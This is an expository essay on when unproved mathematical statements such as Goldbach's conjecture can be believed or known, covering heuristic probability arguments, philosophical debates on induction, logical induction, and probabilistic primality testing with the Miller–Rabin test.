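Both heuristics treat things as unrelated because nobody has found a relation between them. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) try to turn this habit into a precise method. They start with a rule that they credit to the mathematician Terence Tao, among others. If you have probabilities for A and B and know nothing about how they are related, you should estimate the probability of both by multiplying. You revise the estimate if someone points out a connection.

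Twin primes show how a revision works. A number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x, so if the primality of x and x + 2 were independent, both would be prime with probability about 1/(ln x)². Summing this over x up to a million gives about 6,250 pairs. But if x is an odd prime then x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Similar corrections for divisibility by 3, 5, 7 and so on multiply the result by 0.66. The revised estimate is about 8,250, and the true number is 8,169.

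Christiano and colleagues separate two ways such an estimate can be wrong. The calculated probabilities allow for unusually many or few twin primes by chance, but make no allowance for a connection that nobody has noticed. Overlooking such a connection led to the false prediction that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 1.

Their longest example is Fermat's Last Theorem. For fourth powers, the rule gives a 2.8% chance that a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴ has a solution. Checking the case where the larger of a and b is 6 lowers this to 2.3%. Multiplying a, b and c by the same number turns one solution into another, so only solutions without a common factor need counting, which lowers the chance to 1.4%. It rises to 1.7% because powers are more crowded at the lower end of each range, and to 2.2% because every fourth power leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 5. Checking more small cases soon lowers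 the chance of a solution for any exponent above 3 to about 0.01%.

For cubes the rule fails badly. It predicts infinitely many solutions of a³ + b³ = c³, though very sparse ones, with about three expected up to a million. There are none. Finding none up to a million would not be decisive by itself, since the rule gives that about a 5% chance. But the solutions are far from independent. A formula turns any solution into a larger one, and every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way. Since there are no small solutions to start from, there are no large ones either, and the probability that a solution exists is 0 instead of 1.

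The rule did better with a similar equation. Euler conjectured in 1769 that three fourth powers never add up to a fourth power. The rule predicts infinitely many exceptions, very thinly spread. Nobody found one until 1988, so for more than two centuries the lack of examples seemed to favour Euler. The smallest exception is 95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

It is hard to measure how often the rule succeeds. Christiano and colleagues took a random sample from Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, because without a formal standard it is easy to find an argument for whatever one already believes.

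A formal standard would be a program that takes a statement and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. They call this program a heuristic estimator. A proof checker gives no result until it receives a valid proof, but a heuristic estimator would always give a number. They want it to respect proofs, ignore irrelevant arguments, and add up its estimates consistently, but they knew of no estimator that met all their conditions. Multiplying probabilities as if every part were independent fails even for small logical circuits. In one of their examples, this method gives a 47% chance that the circuit outputs 1, when the true figure is 25%, because two parts of the circuit share an input.

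They also think that a heuristic argument can explain why a statement is true. If there are infinitely many twin primes, they suspect that the reason is roughly the argument above, and that there may be no deeper fact to find. Testing random cases could increase confidence in a statement without giving any reason why it is true. If they are right, people who value proofs for understanding could get some of it from a heuristic argument.

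Two later works have added conditions for a good estimator. A chapter of Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), studies which conditions an estimator for circuits can meet. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, because if it could predict that an estimate was too low, it should already have given a higher one.

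### When checked cases are good evidence

*Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (MacFie, 2017) discusses an example from Kurt Gödel in which checking cases seems to work well. The claim is that for every n above 1, at least one digit of π between the nth and the n²th is not 0. Gödel thought that the probability of this claim approaches 1 as we check more values of n. The philosopher George Boolos wondered whether it makes sense to ask what that probability is after a given number of checks.

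The presumption of independence suggests an answer. If the digits of π behave as if random, the eleven digits between the 4th and the 16th are all 0 with probability 1 in 100 billion, and the longer stretches after that are far less likely to be. Checking n = 2 and n = 3 therefore removes almost all of the risk of a counterexample. For M(x), the risk remains however far one checks. In the random walk model, the chance of being outside the bound is about one in five at every large x, and in the wave model the alignments keep recurring, so a long run of successes is very weak evidence about the remaining cases.

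The same number of confirmed cases can therefore be strong evidence for one conjecture and weak evidence for another, depending on whether any failure would probably come early. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Larger even numbers have more and more chances to be such a sum, so a failure would probably come early, and this heuristic argument is consistent with the data.

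## Goldbach's conjecture: can confirmed cases amount to knowledge?

Christian Goldbach raised the conjecture in a letter to Euler in 1742, and Euler replied that he considered it a completely certain theorem, although he could not prove it. Mathematicians are still in much the same position. Several famous problems fell in the autumn of 2026, but nobody had proved or refuted this one by early December. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint of 4 December, still treats it as open. (The preprint is about a Lean file that only appears to prove the conjecture. The file replaces an equation with a subtraction that can't go below 0, and so Lean accepts 3 and 3 as the two primes for every even number from 6 up.)

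In September 2026 an AI system proved a weaker version of the conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. For example, 20 is 8 + 12, and 8 and 12 each have three. Goldbach's conjecture implies this because a prime has exactly one prime factor. About half of all whole numbers have an odd number of prime factors, so the weaker version is far easier to satisfy. Yet in 2024 Alexander Mangerel could prove it only for sufficiently large even numbers, and only by assuming the generalized Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra removed both restrictions, according to 新智元's *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破！*, a Chinese news report. The model began with a two-page argument for multiples of 4, and the full proof has passed Lean's checks.

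### Counting the ways

Tomás Oliveira e Silva and colleagues have checked Goldbach's conjecture for every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸. None came close to failing, since each can be written as the sum of two primes, one of which is at most 9,781.

The random model of the primes shows why. A number near t is prime with probability about 1/ln t, so if primes occurred independently, p and 1,000,000 − p would both be prime with probability 1/(ln p × ln(1,000,000 − p)). Adding this up for every p to 500,000 gives about 3,077 pairs of primes that sum to one million.

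Divisibility by small primes changes the estimate, as it did for twin primes:

- One million is even, so if p is odd then 1,000,000 − p is odd too. This doubles the estimate.
- One million leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. Both numbers avoid being multiples of 3 only if p leaves a remainder of 2, which has probability 1/3. Independence would make it 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, so the estimate falls by a factor of 3/4.
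- One million is a multiple of 5, so if p is not a multiple of 5, neither is the other number. The probability is 4/5 instead of 16/25, and the estimate rises by a factor of 5/4.

The factors for 7, 11 and so on are all slightly below 1. Together the corrections multiply the estimate by 1.76, which gives 5,417. The true number of ways is 5,402.

The prediction also varies correctly from one even number to the next. It is about 4,200 for 999,998 and 8,100 for 1,000,002, which is a multiple of 3.

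If the expected number of pairs is λ, the chance of getting none is about e^(−λ). The last column of this table uses the true count as λ.

| Even number | Ways to write it as a sum of two primes | Chance of no way, if primes were random |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 400 |
| 1,000 | 28 | 1 in 10¹² |
| 10,000 | 127 | 1 in 10⁵⁵ |
| 100,000 | 810 | 1 in 10³⁵² |
| 1,000,000 | 5,402 | 1 in 10²³⁴⁶ |

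The number of ways to write an even number as the sum of two primes grows almost as fast as the even number itself, and the chance of failure falls exponentially as the number of ways increases. Just above 4 × 10¹⁸, every even number should have at least 1.5 × 10¹⁵ ways. The chances of failure for the infinitely many unchecked numbers therefore add up to about 1 in a number with 650 trillion digits.

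Mathematicians have proved much less. According to Mikawa (1992), in *On the Exceptional Set in Goldbach's Problem*, G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood showed in 1923 that the number of exceptions up to x grows hardly faster than the square root of x, assuming an extended form of the Riemann hypothesis. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) describes a machine-checked proof from November 2026. Even if the extended hypothesis is true, the bound still allows infinitely many exceptions.

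### Are the checked numbers a fair sample?

Four quintillion, like every number that anyone can check, is tiny compared with almost all other numbers. The philosopher Alan Baker built an argument on this in *Is There A Problem Of Induction For Mathematics?* (2007). Size affects the properties of numbers. Primes and squares, for instance, are much rarer around 10 billion than between 200 and 300. So any sample we can take is biased, and Baker concluded that checking cases should not raise anyone's confidence at all in a general claim about numbers.

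Baker was developing Gottlob Frege's remark that position in the number series is "not a matter of indifference" in the way that position in space is. The remark bears on an obvious objection to Baker, that scientists also have a biased sample because they have only observed things near the Earth. Baker answered that nobody has reason to think copper behaves differently far away, whereas everybody knows that large numbers can behave differently from small ones.

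In *Enumerative Induction in Mathematics* (2024), Baker still thinks the sample is biased, but now argues that the bias makes the evidence stronger. Small numbers have many special properties and boundary cases, so a false generalization is more likely to fail among them. For Goldbach's conjecture, the table shows a more specific reason. In the checked range, 12 is the largest number that can be written as a sum of two primes in only one way (5 + 7), and 68 is the largest with only two ways. Someone hoping to refute the conjecture should therefore start with the smallest numbers. A random sample of hundred-digit numbers would be more representative, but it would be a weak test, since they would almost certainly pass even if some small number had failed.

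This is less convincing as a general rule. Baker's own opening example is Pólya's question about numbers with an odd number of prime factors, which Pólya had checked up to 1,500 and which fails at 906,150,257. For that pattern, and for Mertens's, small numbers were the easy cases. Baker claims only that small numbers are typically the harder test and that checking gives some support. But nobody can tell whether small numbers are the harder or easier test of a particular conjecture without some idea of why it might be true or false, and with such an idea, the evidence is no longer just a list of confirmed cases.

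Mathematicians seem to think about it this way. Paseau (2021), in *Arithmetic, enumerative induction and size bias*, notes that they distrust a list of small cases when they have no other reasons to believe a claim. In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* (2023), the mathematician Timothy Gowers guesses that most mathematicians who knew only that Goldbach's conjecture had been checked to 4 × 10¹⁸ would think it probably true, but would worry that it was one of the rare conjectures whose smallest counterexample is enormous.

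The match between the predicted and actual numbers of ways to write even numbers as the sum of two primes removes nearly all of Gowers's doubt. The random model makes a much more general claim than Goldbach did, so it has more opportunities to be wrong, and its predictions are precise enough that a wrong model would be very unlikely to match the counts. If Gowers is right, checking the conjecture up to 4 × 10¹⁸ adds less support than it appears to, because tables of the counts up to a few million would already make a strong case.

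The main remaining risk is an unnoticed connection among the primes. The same kind of reasoning predicted infinitely many solutions of a³ + b³ = c³, and there are none. But a connection that refuted Goldbach would have to be very strange. It would have to eliminate every one of the 10¹⁵ or more pairs expected for some large even number, while leaving the counts for smaller numbers almost exactly as the random model predicts.

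### Would a counterexample need a reason?

Goldbach's conjecture is already either true or false, so it isn't obvious what calling it "almost certainly true" means. Gowers suggests that such judgments are about whether there are likely to be reasons for a statement. He connects reasons to truth with what he calls the no-miracle principle, which is that surprising mathematical statements are never true by accident.

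Gowers uses the digits of π to show how this works. Mathematicians believe that every digit appears equally often in the long run, though they can't even prove that the digits don't eventually all become 0s and 1s. He argues that any lasting bias would need a reason, and that almost any reason he can imagine would have produced a visible bias in the first million digits. He admits that e^(π√163), the near-whole number in the discussion of Euler's sum, looks like a warning against this reasoning. But in that case a pattern holds for a while and then stops. A pattern in π would have to begin only after the 62.8 trillion digits that people had computed, and he finds it very hard to imagine what could cause that.

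DeDeo (2024), in *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons*, gives the same argument for Goldbach's conjecture and then questions it. A counterexample would be an outrageous coincidence, so it would need a reason, and that reason would probably have affected the counts already. But if some thousand-digit even number were an exception, the only proof might be to subtract every smaller prime from it and show that the result is never prime. That would take far longer than the age of the universe, and nobody would call it a good reason. Results in complexity theory imply, under a widely believed assumption, that a great many true statements have no short proof. DeDeo suspects that mathematicians may find reasons everywhere partly because they avoid statements that don't seem to have any.

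He may be right that many mathematical truths hold for no good reason, but that doesn't make a counterexample to Goldbach any more likely. A million coin tosses always produce some particular sequence for no reason, but nobody expects them all to be heads. Truths without reasons count against the random model only if they are more common than it predicts, and it predicts practically no counterexamples to Goldbach.

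The conjecture might be one of these truths. *Logical Probability of Goldbach's Conjecture*, a forum post, suggests that it may hold simply because so many pairs of numbers add up to each large number, with no underlying rule. In that case there might be no proof to find.

### Lange's argument that only proof gives knowledge

The philosopher Marc Lange accepts that evidence short of proof can be strong, but denies that it can give knowledge. He proposes that we know a claim only if, were it to turn out false despite the evidence for it, we could justly expect there to be an explanation for that.

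In Lange's view, confirmed cases cannot give us knowledge of Goldbach's conjecture, because it might fail without any explanation, however unlikely that is. Suppose it holds up to some 40-digit number and fails there. Perhaps each prime below that number just happens to leave a composite number when subtracted from it, and nothing explains why this occurs there and nowhere earlier. By contrast, if what looks like a proof has a false conclusion, one of its steps must be wrong, and the mistake explains how you were misled. Errors in science also have explanations. If a thousand samples of copper have conducted electricity and the next does not, a chemist will expect to find an impurity or a broken meter.

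His condition also explains why a lottery player with one ticket in a million doesn't seem to know that she will lose. If she won, no one would look for an explanation. Lange can say that Goldbach's conjecture is like the ticket, and that longer odds would make no difference.

Lange and Gowers disagree on the factual question of whether a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture would have an explanation. Gowers holds as a principle that it would, and if he is right, belief in the conjecture passes Lange's own test. Lange needs a case like DeDeo's thousand-digit exception. The random model supports Lange, because if the primes behave as if random, a counterexample would be a fluke.

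The condition also seems too strict outside mathematics. Most people would say they know that the air in a room won't all move into one half of it in the next minute. Yet the molecules could do this by chance, perhaps with no further explanation. If we nevertheless know that they won't, the possibility of an unexplained fluke can't be what rules out knowing Goldbach's conjecture. Lange could reply that we don't strictly know this about the air, but that would make his position less attractive.

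### Belief and knowledge without proof

Levy (2022), in *The price of mathematical scepticism*, goes further than Lange and denies that checked cases even justify belief. He says that only proof or intuition can justify it, and that "inductive evidence, however strong, is not sufficient grounds for belief." In January 2022, the smallest even number that nobody had checked was 4.01 × 10¹⁸ + 4, and Levy holds that we should doubt that it is the sum of two primes.

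This is consistent, but very hard to accept. An ordinary computer could find a suitable pair almost at once, and it is difficult to imagine Levy betting at even odds that it would fail. He also mentions, but sets aside, the difficulty that mathematicians trust proofs checked by a computer or a colleague, and that this trust is itself based on past experience. If induction can't justify belief, most people aren't justified in believing Fermat's Last Theorem.

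Paseau takes the opposite view. He told 3:16 AM, a magazine of interviews with philosophers, that a mathematician who is asked whether we know Goldbach's conjecture will reply that there is no proof, as if that settled the question. He thinks this attitude is wrong. The lack of a proof shows that the conjecture is not a theorem, but showing that nobody knows it requires a further argument, such as Lange's.

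The philosopher James Franklin makes the related claim that evidence supports a conjecture to an objective degree, as it supports a verdict in court or a theory in science, and that mathematics is therefore partly an experimental subject. In one of his examples, repeated by Aberdein, anyone who supervises a doctoral student must choose a problem that is still open but likely to be solved within a few years, and so has to judge unproved statements on the evidence. Gowers makes the same point about research in general, because a mathematician trying to derive Q from P has to decide which intermediate statements are probably true before working for months on one of them.

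These examples show that mathematicians need well-founded beliefs about unproved statements, which is enough to answer Levy. They don't show that such beliefs are knowledge, since a researcher can sensibly act on a statement that has only a 70% chance of being true. The case for knowledge depends on the evidence for Goldbach in particular, and on that Paseau's view seems at least as reasonable as Lange's. Belief in the conjecture is plainly justified, but whether it counts as knowledge depends largely on what one says about flukes.

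### Why ordinary probability does not fit

This discussion has treated credences in unproved statements as ordinary probabilities, but standard probability theory does not allow them. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Every theorem follows from the axioms, so anyone certain of the axioms must give every theorem a probability of 1, whether or not anyone has proved it. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience.

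Before doing any division, a sensible person might put the chance that 30,031 is prime at about one in five. Probability theory permits only 0, because 30,031 is 59 × 509. Similarly, the probability of Goldbach's conjecture is already 1 if it has a proof and 0 if it has a counterexample. The theory allows a number in between only if the axioms can't settle the question.

The usual defence of the rules of probability is that someone whose credences break them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. But this argument assumes a bookmaker with unlimited ability to calculate. To exploit someone who is unsure whether 30,031 is prime, for example, the bookmaker needs to know how the number factors.

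MacFie also points out that the best possible forecast for any single mathematical statement is its truth value, and that a program could have the right answer built in by luck. So it makes sense to grade a forecasting method over many questions, but not to ask for the correct probability of one. This is a problem for a prediction by the mathematician Doron Zeilberger, who imagined a paper from about 2100 announcing that Goldbach's conjecture is true with probability greater than 0.99999. Such a figure has a clear meaning for a test whose error rate is known, as with some tests for primes. Without a known error rate, MacFie expects the figure to be partly subjective. Corfield (2001), in *Bayesianism in Mathematics*, reports a similar complaint about applying probability to real theories, that everything depends on the credences one starts with, and concedes that it has some merit.

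### Logical induction

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed logical induction as a way around the problem. They kept the idea that good credences can't be exploited, but limited the opponents to those who could actually do the calculations.

They imagined a market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true, and its price, between 0 and 1, serves as the market's credence. Each day a theorem prover releases more results. The traders are computer programs that use the prices to choose what to buy and sell, each within a reasonable running time. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. Some statements may never be settled, so the rules value a trader's shares under every assignment of true and false that is consistent with the results released so far.

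Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can set prices that no such trader exploits. The algorithm simulates more and more of the traders, gives each a limited budget, and looks for prices at which their combined trades would gain almost nothing, however the open questions turn out. Such prices always exist because, under the rules, a small change in a price can cause only a small change in what a trader orders.

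These prices can stay well below 1 for a theorem that nobody has proved. If no feasible program can predict some very distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is 7" approaches 0.1. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the market eventually gives a price near 1 to "the nth even number is a sum of two primes" by day n, even when checking that number would take much longer. If it kept the price low, a trader could profit without limit by buying a share in every case. This supports a modest kind of induction that Levy rejects, from the cases already checked to the next one.

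It does less for the conjecture itself. If a proof exists, the conjecture's price will approach 1, and if a counterexample exists, it will approach 0. But if the conjecture is true and can't be proved from the axioms, its price converges to a value below 1, even though the theorem prover eventually confirms every case.

The guarantees also apply only in the long run. Anyone could replace the market's prices for the first billion days with arbitrary numbers, and the market would still satisfy the definition, because a trader can make only a limited profit from a limited number of bad prices. So the theory permits a price of either 0.99 or 0.01 for Goldbach's conjecture today. Early prices depend on the budgets the algorithm happens to give its traders, much as ordinary credences depend on the priors one starts with. The algorithm is also far too slow to run on a question like this. Garrabrant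 and colleagues showed that a reasoner can be uncertain about mathematics without being open to exploitation, but not how confident anyone should be in Goldbach's conjecture now.

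## Testing whether a number is prime: when the chance of error is tiny

Nobody can say how likely the evidence for Goldbach's conjecture is to mislead. For the narrower question of whether a particular large number is prime, there is a test with a proven upper limit on its chance of error. A computer can make that limit as low as anyone likes in a fraction of a second, though most mathematicians still don't count the result as a proof.

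Encryption programs need such a test because they use random primes hundreds of digits long. They draw random numbers and test each one until they find a prime, and the density of the primes determines how many draws to expect, as Key Material's *The Riemann hypothesis and cryptography* (2026) explains. They can't test each number by trying every possible factor, because a 1,024-bit number, which has about 308 digits, would require more than 10¹⁵⁰ divisions.

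### The Miller–Rabin test

Gary Miller found the idea behind the test in 1976, and Michael Rabin turned it into a random test in 1980. To test an odd number N:

1. Halve N − 1 until the result is odd. Call the odd number d and the number of halvings s.
2. Pick a random whole number a, the base, from 2 to N − 2.
3. Divide aᵈ by N and keep the remainder. If it is 1 or N − 1, N passes.
4. Otherwise square the remainder, divide by N again and keep the new remainder. Do this up to s − 1 times. If N − 1 comes up, N passes.
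5. If N − 1 never comes up, N is composite, which means that it has smaller factors.

A prime passes the test with every base. By Fermat's little theorem, if N is prime then aᴺ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N, so one more squaring at the end of step 4 would always give 1. If the square of a remainder r leaves 1, then N divides (r − 1)(r + 1). A prime that divides a product must divide one of the factors, so r is either 1 or N − 1. Applying this backwards from the final 1 shows that a prime's remainders are either all 1s or include N − 1.

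Take N = 561. Halving 560 four times gives 35, so d = 35 and s = 4. With base 2, the first remainder is 263, and the three squarings give 166, 67 and 1. Since none of these remainders is 560, 561 is composite. The remainders also give two factors of 561. The square of 67 leaves remainder 1, so 561 divides 67² − 1, which equals 66 × 68. It shares the factor 33 with 66 and the factor 17 with 68.

With base 50 the first remainder is 560, and 561 passes. Anyone who happened to pick 50 would learn nothing.

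Only 8 of the 558 possible bases mislead in this way, so a random base exposes 561 as composite about 98.6% of the time. Some composites are harder to detect. For 703 (19 × 37), 160 of the 700 possible bases mislead, or 23%. Rabin proved that the proportion never exceeds a quarter. If the bases are chosen independently, a composite passes fifty rounds with probability at most 1/4⁵⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹.

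### From the bound to a probability

That figure is the chance that a composite number passes the test. A user wants to know the chance that a number is composite given that it passed, which depends on how likely the number was to be prime before the test.

About one in 710 whole numbers with 1,024 bits is prime, or one in 355 of the odd ones. The odds that a random odd number of this size is composite are therefore 354 to 1. Each time the number passes the test, these odds are divided by at least 4. After fifty passes they are at most 354 × 8 × 10⁻³¹, or about 3 × 10⁻²⁸.

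| Rounds passed | Greatest chance that a composite passes them all | Greatest probability that this number is composite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 98.9% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 26% |
| 10 | 1 in a million | 0.03% |
| 20 | 9 × 10⁻¹³ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 50 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 3 × 10⁻²⁸ |

After one round, the bound doesn't rule out that the number is almost certainly composite. The true chance that it is composite is far lower, because most large composites fail with nearly every base. Ivan Damgård, Peter Landrock and Carl Pomerance proved in 1993 that if a program draws random 600-bit odd numbers until one passes a single round, the chance that this number is composite is below 1 in 10²². Their result covers numbers drawn at random. If a stranger supplies the number, only Rabin's bound applies, and the odds before the test are a matter of judgment.

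That judgment matters much less here than it did for Goldbach's conjecture. Easwaran (2009) points out in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* that the number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the starting odds against the number being prime. Someone who starts with odds a million times higher than her colleague's needs only ten more rounds to reach the same confidence.

### Comparing the risk with other risks

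A computer is much more likely to malfunction than the test is to give a wrong result. Bianca Schroeder, Eduardo Pinheiro and Wolf-Dietrich Weber reported in 2009 that about 8% of the memory modules in Google's servers had at least one error in a year. A module holds roughly ten billion bits, and fifty rounds of the test might take a tenth of a second. Suppose the only bit that matters is the one recording whether the number passed. The chance of an error in that bit during the test is then about 2 × 10⁻²⁰, nearly a hundred million times greater than the test's own 3 × 10⁻²⁸ chance of error. The estimate is crude, and servers correct most such errors, but it would have to be wrong by a very large factor to change the comparison.

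Nobody has measured how often published proofs are wrong, but any plausible rate is far higher than the primality test's chance of error. De Toffoli (2024) recalls in *Proofs for a Price* that the Fields medallist Vladimir Voevodsky discovered in 2013 that a result he had published more than ten years earlier was false.

### Fallis's challenge

Mathematicians accept long proofs despite a real chance of error. In *The Epistemic Status of Probabilistic Proof* (1997), the philosopher Don Fallis argued that if they are after truth, they have no good reason to reject a method with a smaller chance of error.

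His main example in 1997 was a test that uses DNA to decide whether a network of one-way links has a route that visits every point exactly once. A chemist makes strands of DNA that stand for the points and links, lets them join up in a test tube, and filters out every strand that doesn't represent such a route. Any strand that remains represents a route. If none remains, there is almost certainly no route, and starting with more copies of the strands can make the chance of error as small as one likes.

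In *What Do Mathematicians Want?*, Fallis (2002) compares Rabin's test with trial division, which checks every possible factor. Everyone accepts trial division as a proof, but for a 20-digit number it can take five billion divisions by odd numbers alone, while fifty rounds of Rabin's test take about five thousand multiplications. Trial division can easily be less reliable, because the longer calculation has many more places to go wrong.

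Trial division gives no more insight into why a number is prime than Rabin's test does, so mathematicians who want proofs to give understanding seem to have no reason to prefer it here. The total risk can also stay tiny when results build on one another. An argument that relied on a million primes, each with an error probability of 3 × 10⁻²⁸, would have a total risk from this source of at most 3 × 10⁻²².

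A more promising difference is that trial division can't give a wrong answer if nobody makes a mistake, whereas Rabin's test can. Fallis accepts this difference but asks why anyone should mind being wrong through bad luck more than through carelessness, especially when the total risk of error is lower. He compares mathematicians to medieval courts, which could convict someone of a capital crime only on a confession or the testimony of two eyewitnesses, however strong the circumstantial evidence.

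On an email list in 1998, the philosopher Neil Tennant gave the orthodox view that inductive evidence for a mathematical claim is simply inferior to proof. Fallis (1998), in *More on probabilistic proof*, replied that this was not a foregone conclusion. In another message, he was inclined to think that the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, ought to publish results that rest on such tests. Journals haven't adopted this proposal. A team looking for a counterexample to the bunkbed conjecture, a statement about random networks, expected journals to reject a counterexample that was only almost certain to be correct.

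### Can a reader check it from the page?

Easwaran accepts nearly all of Fallis's argument but thinks Fallis overlooked a difference between proofs and random tests. He calls a proof transferable if its steps alone can convince a relevant expert, whether or not she trusts the author. He thinks ordinary proofs are transferable, even when they skip steps, but random tests are not.

An author could print fifty different bases with which the composite number 703 passes the test, and every calculation would be correct. A reader has no reason to be impressed by such a list unless she believes that the author picked the bases at random and left out none that failed, and she cannot check either from the page.

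Using a public list of bases, such as successive digits of π, would stop authors from choosing bases to suit the number, but they could still choose a composite number that passes with the listed bases. The number 3,215,031,751 passes with 2, 3, 5 and 7, even though it equals 151 × 751 × 28,351. This matters when a theorem needs only some prime from a large set, because the author can search the set for such a composite.

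Jackson (2009) replies in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable* that the reader can run the test herself with her own random bases. Easwaran had anticipated this reply and said that the reader would then have new evidence, whereas someone who follows a proof goes through the same steps as its author. Jackson answers that readers of ordinary proofs don't all go through the same steps either. A paper may say "since 3/10 < 4/13" and leave one reader to cross-multiply and another to compare decimals. Many accepted proofs therefore lack transferability if it requires identical steps, while random tests have it if readers only need to be able to convince themselves without trusting the author. Jackson adds that the author's list of bases is a report of what she did one day, not part of the mathematics she wants to convey.

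Jackson seems right that a reader need not take a prime on trust. His reply works less well when the test takes a lot of computing, since a reader can check one page of a long proof but not one page of someone else's random choices. In *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians* (2011), Fallis replies that he had considered only what individual mathematicians want, and grants that the community's goals matter too. He still denies that those goals explain a complete rejection of random tests.

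Easwaran also says that transferability is a virtue for a community but irrelevant to an individual deciding what to believe. He compares random tests to laboratory experiments, which readers can repeat but can't verify from the page, and he leaves open whether mathematicians should accept the tests as scientists accept experiments. So even if he is right about journals, someone who has run fifty rounds of the test on her own computer has excellent reason to believe that her number is prime.

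It is harder to say whether she knows it. Hamami argues in *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge* that if a random test alone can give knowledge, then a lottery player can also know from the odds alone that her ticket will lose, which most philosophers deny. Easwaran had pointed out that a ticket holder would have the same evidence if her ticket were the winner, whereas the test would almost certainly have exposed a composite number. This makes the test much better evidence than the odds on a ticket. But whoever runs the test still has only the odds as grounds for thinking she did not draw fifty misleading bases. Martin Smith argues in *Between Probability and Certainty* (2016) that a belief is justified only if, given the evidence, its being false would call for an explanation, so high odds are not enough. A composite that passed would be a fluke with no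 further explanation, so the test does not meet this condition or the similar one that Marc Lange sets for knowledge.

### Theorems with a price

Doron Zeilberger (1993) extended the idea from single numbers to theorems in *Theorems for a Price*. He predicted that mathematicians would publish theorems with a probability of being true and the price of becoming certain. His imaginary paper on Goldbach's conjecture gives a probability above 0.99999 and puts the price of certainty at $10 billion. In this scheme, a theorem that depends on two priced theorems costs the sum of their prices.

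He was thinking of a method he and Herbert Wilf had found by which a computer can prove a large class of identities, or statements that two formulas are always equal. The method reduces an identity to the question of whether a system of linear equations has a solution. The equations contain letters as well as numbers, and solving them can take a very long time, but replacing the letters with particular numbers makes this much faster. A random system with more equations than unknowns rarely has a solution, so if the equations can be solved for several choices of numbers, the identity is very probably true.

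The price in this scheme has a clearer meaning than the probability. Zeilberger gives no limit like Rabin's one in four and observes only that an accidental solution is unlikely. The probabilities would also need as much care as the prices, because if a theorem relied on a thousand others, each with a 0.99999 probability of being true, the chance that at least one was false could be as high as 1%.

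The mathematician George Andrews, who used and admired Zeilberger's methods, published a rebuttal. He saw "not one scintilla of evidence" in Zeilberger's work that mathematics was about to give up rigour. To change Andrews's mind, Zeilberger would have to produce identities discovered by a computer that mattered elsewhere in mathematics and were too complicated for his own algorithm to prove.

Unlike Zeilberger, De Toffoli expects computers to make mathematics more rigorous, because proof assistants can find mistakes that human readers miss. Zeilberger (2024), in *Opinion 189*, conceded that she was right about "tomorrow" but hoped to be right about the day after. So far the trend supports her. Zeilberger expected absolute certainty to require more and more resources, but computers can now write out, in days, formal proofs that would once have taken people decades. He could still be right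 about statements whose shortest proofs are too long for any computer.

### A fast test without randomness

In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a fast test that is never wrong, now known as AKS. It is based on the expansion of (x + 1)ᴺ. If N is prime, every coefficient between the first and last is a multiple of N, and if N is composite, at least one of them is not. For example, (x + 1)³ is x³ + 3x² + 3x + 1, but (x + 1)⁴ has a 6 in the middle, which is not a multiple of 4. A large N has far too many coefficients to check, but Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena proved that checking a much smaller set of related equations, along with a few simple conditions, is enough.

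Their test settled a famous theoretical question by showing that a computer can always decide whether a number is prime, without randomness or unproved assumptions, in a time that grows only as a power of the number of digits. It made little difference in practice, because it is much slower than Miller–Rabin and mathematicians already had other ways to prove that particular large numbers are prime. Researchers are still trying to speed up tests of this kind, for example in *An Improved Randomized AKS-class Primality Proving Algorithm* (Fan, 2026).

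Fallis allowed that AKS might turn out to be more reliable than Rabin's test, but he didn't think this would explain why mathematicians reject random tests. They also accept trial division, which is less reliable than Rabin's test.

Miller's original version of the test also used no randomness, but its guarantee depended on the generalized Riemann hypothesis. PrimePages' *Miller's test* explains that, if the hypothesis is true, a number N that passes with every base below 2(ln N)² must be prime. The proof of November 2026 covers the form of the hypothesis that the test needs, and Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof passed all his computer checks. Miller's test therefore now gives a proof that a number is prime. It also avoids Easwaran's difficulty, since the list of bases is fixed and no composite passes with all of them.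 For a 1,024-bit number the list has about a million bases, so removing the remaining 3 × 10⁻²⁸ of doubt takes about 20,000 times as much computing as the fifty random rounds, with correspondingly more chances for hardware errors.

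## The bunkbed conjecture: intuition and computer search against a counterexample

In 1985 the Dutch physicist Pieter Kasteleyn posed a conjecture about random networks that almost everyone who saw it thought was obviously true. In *The bunkbed conjecture is false*, Gladkov, Pak and Zimin (2025) disproved it with an explicit counterexample. They had earlier searched for one by computer and found nothing, and they stopped partly because they expected mathematicians would not accept a counterexample that was only 99.99% certain.

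### Two levels joined by posts

A graph is a set of points (vertices), some of which are joined by lines (edges). Take a triangle with corners u, v and w. Put an identical triangle directly above it, with corners u′, v′ and w′, and join w to w′ with a vertical post. Now toss a coin for each of the triangles' six sides and erase that side if the coin lands heads, but always keep the post.

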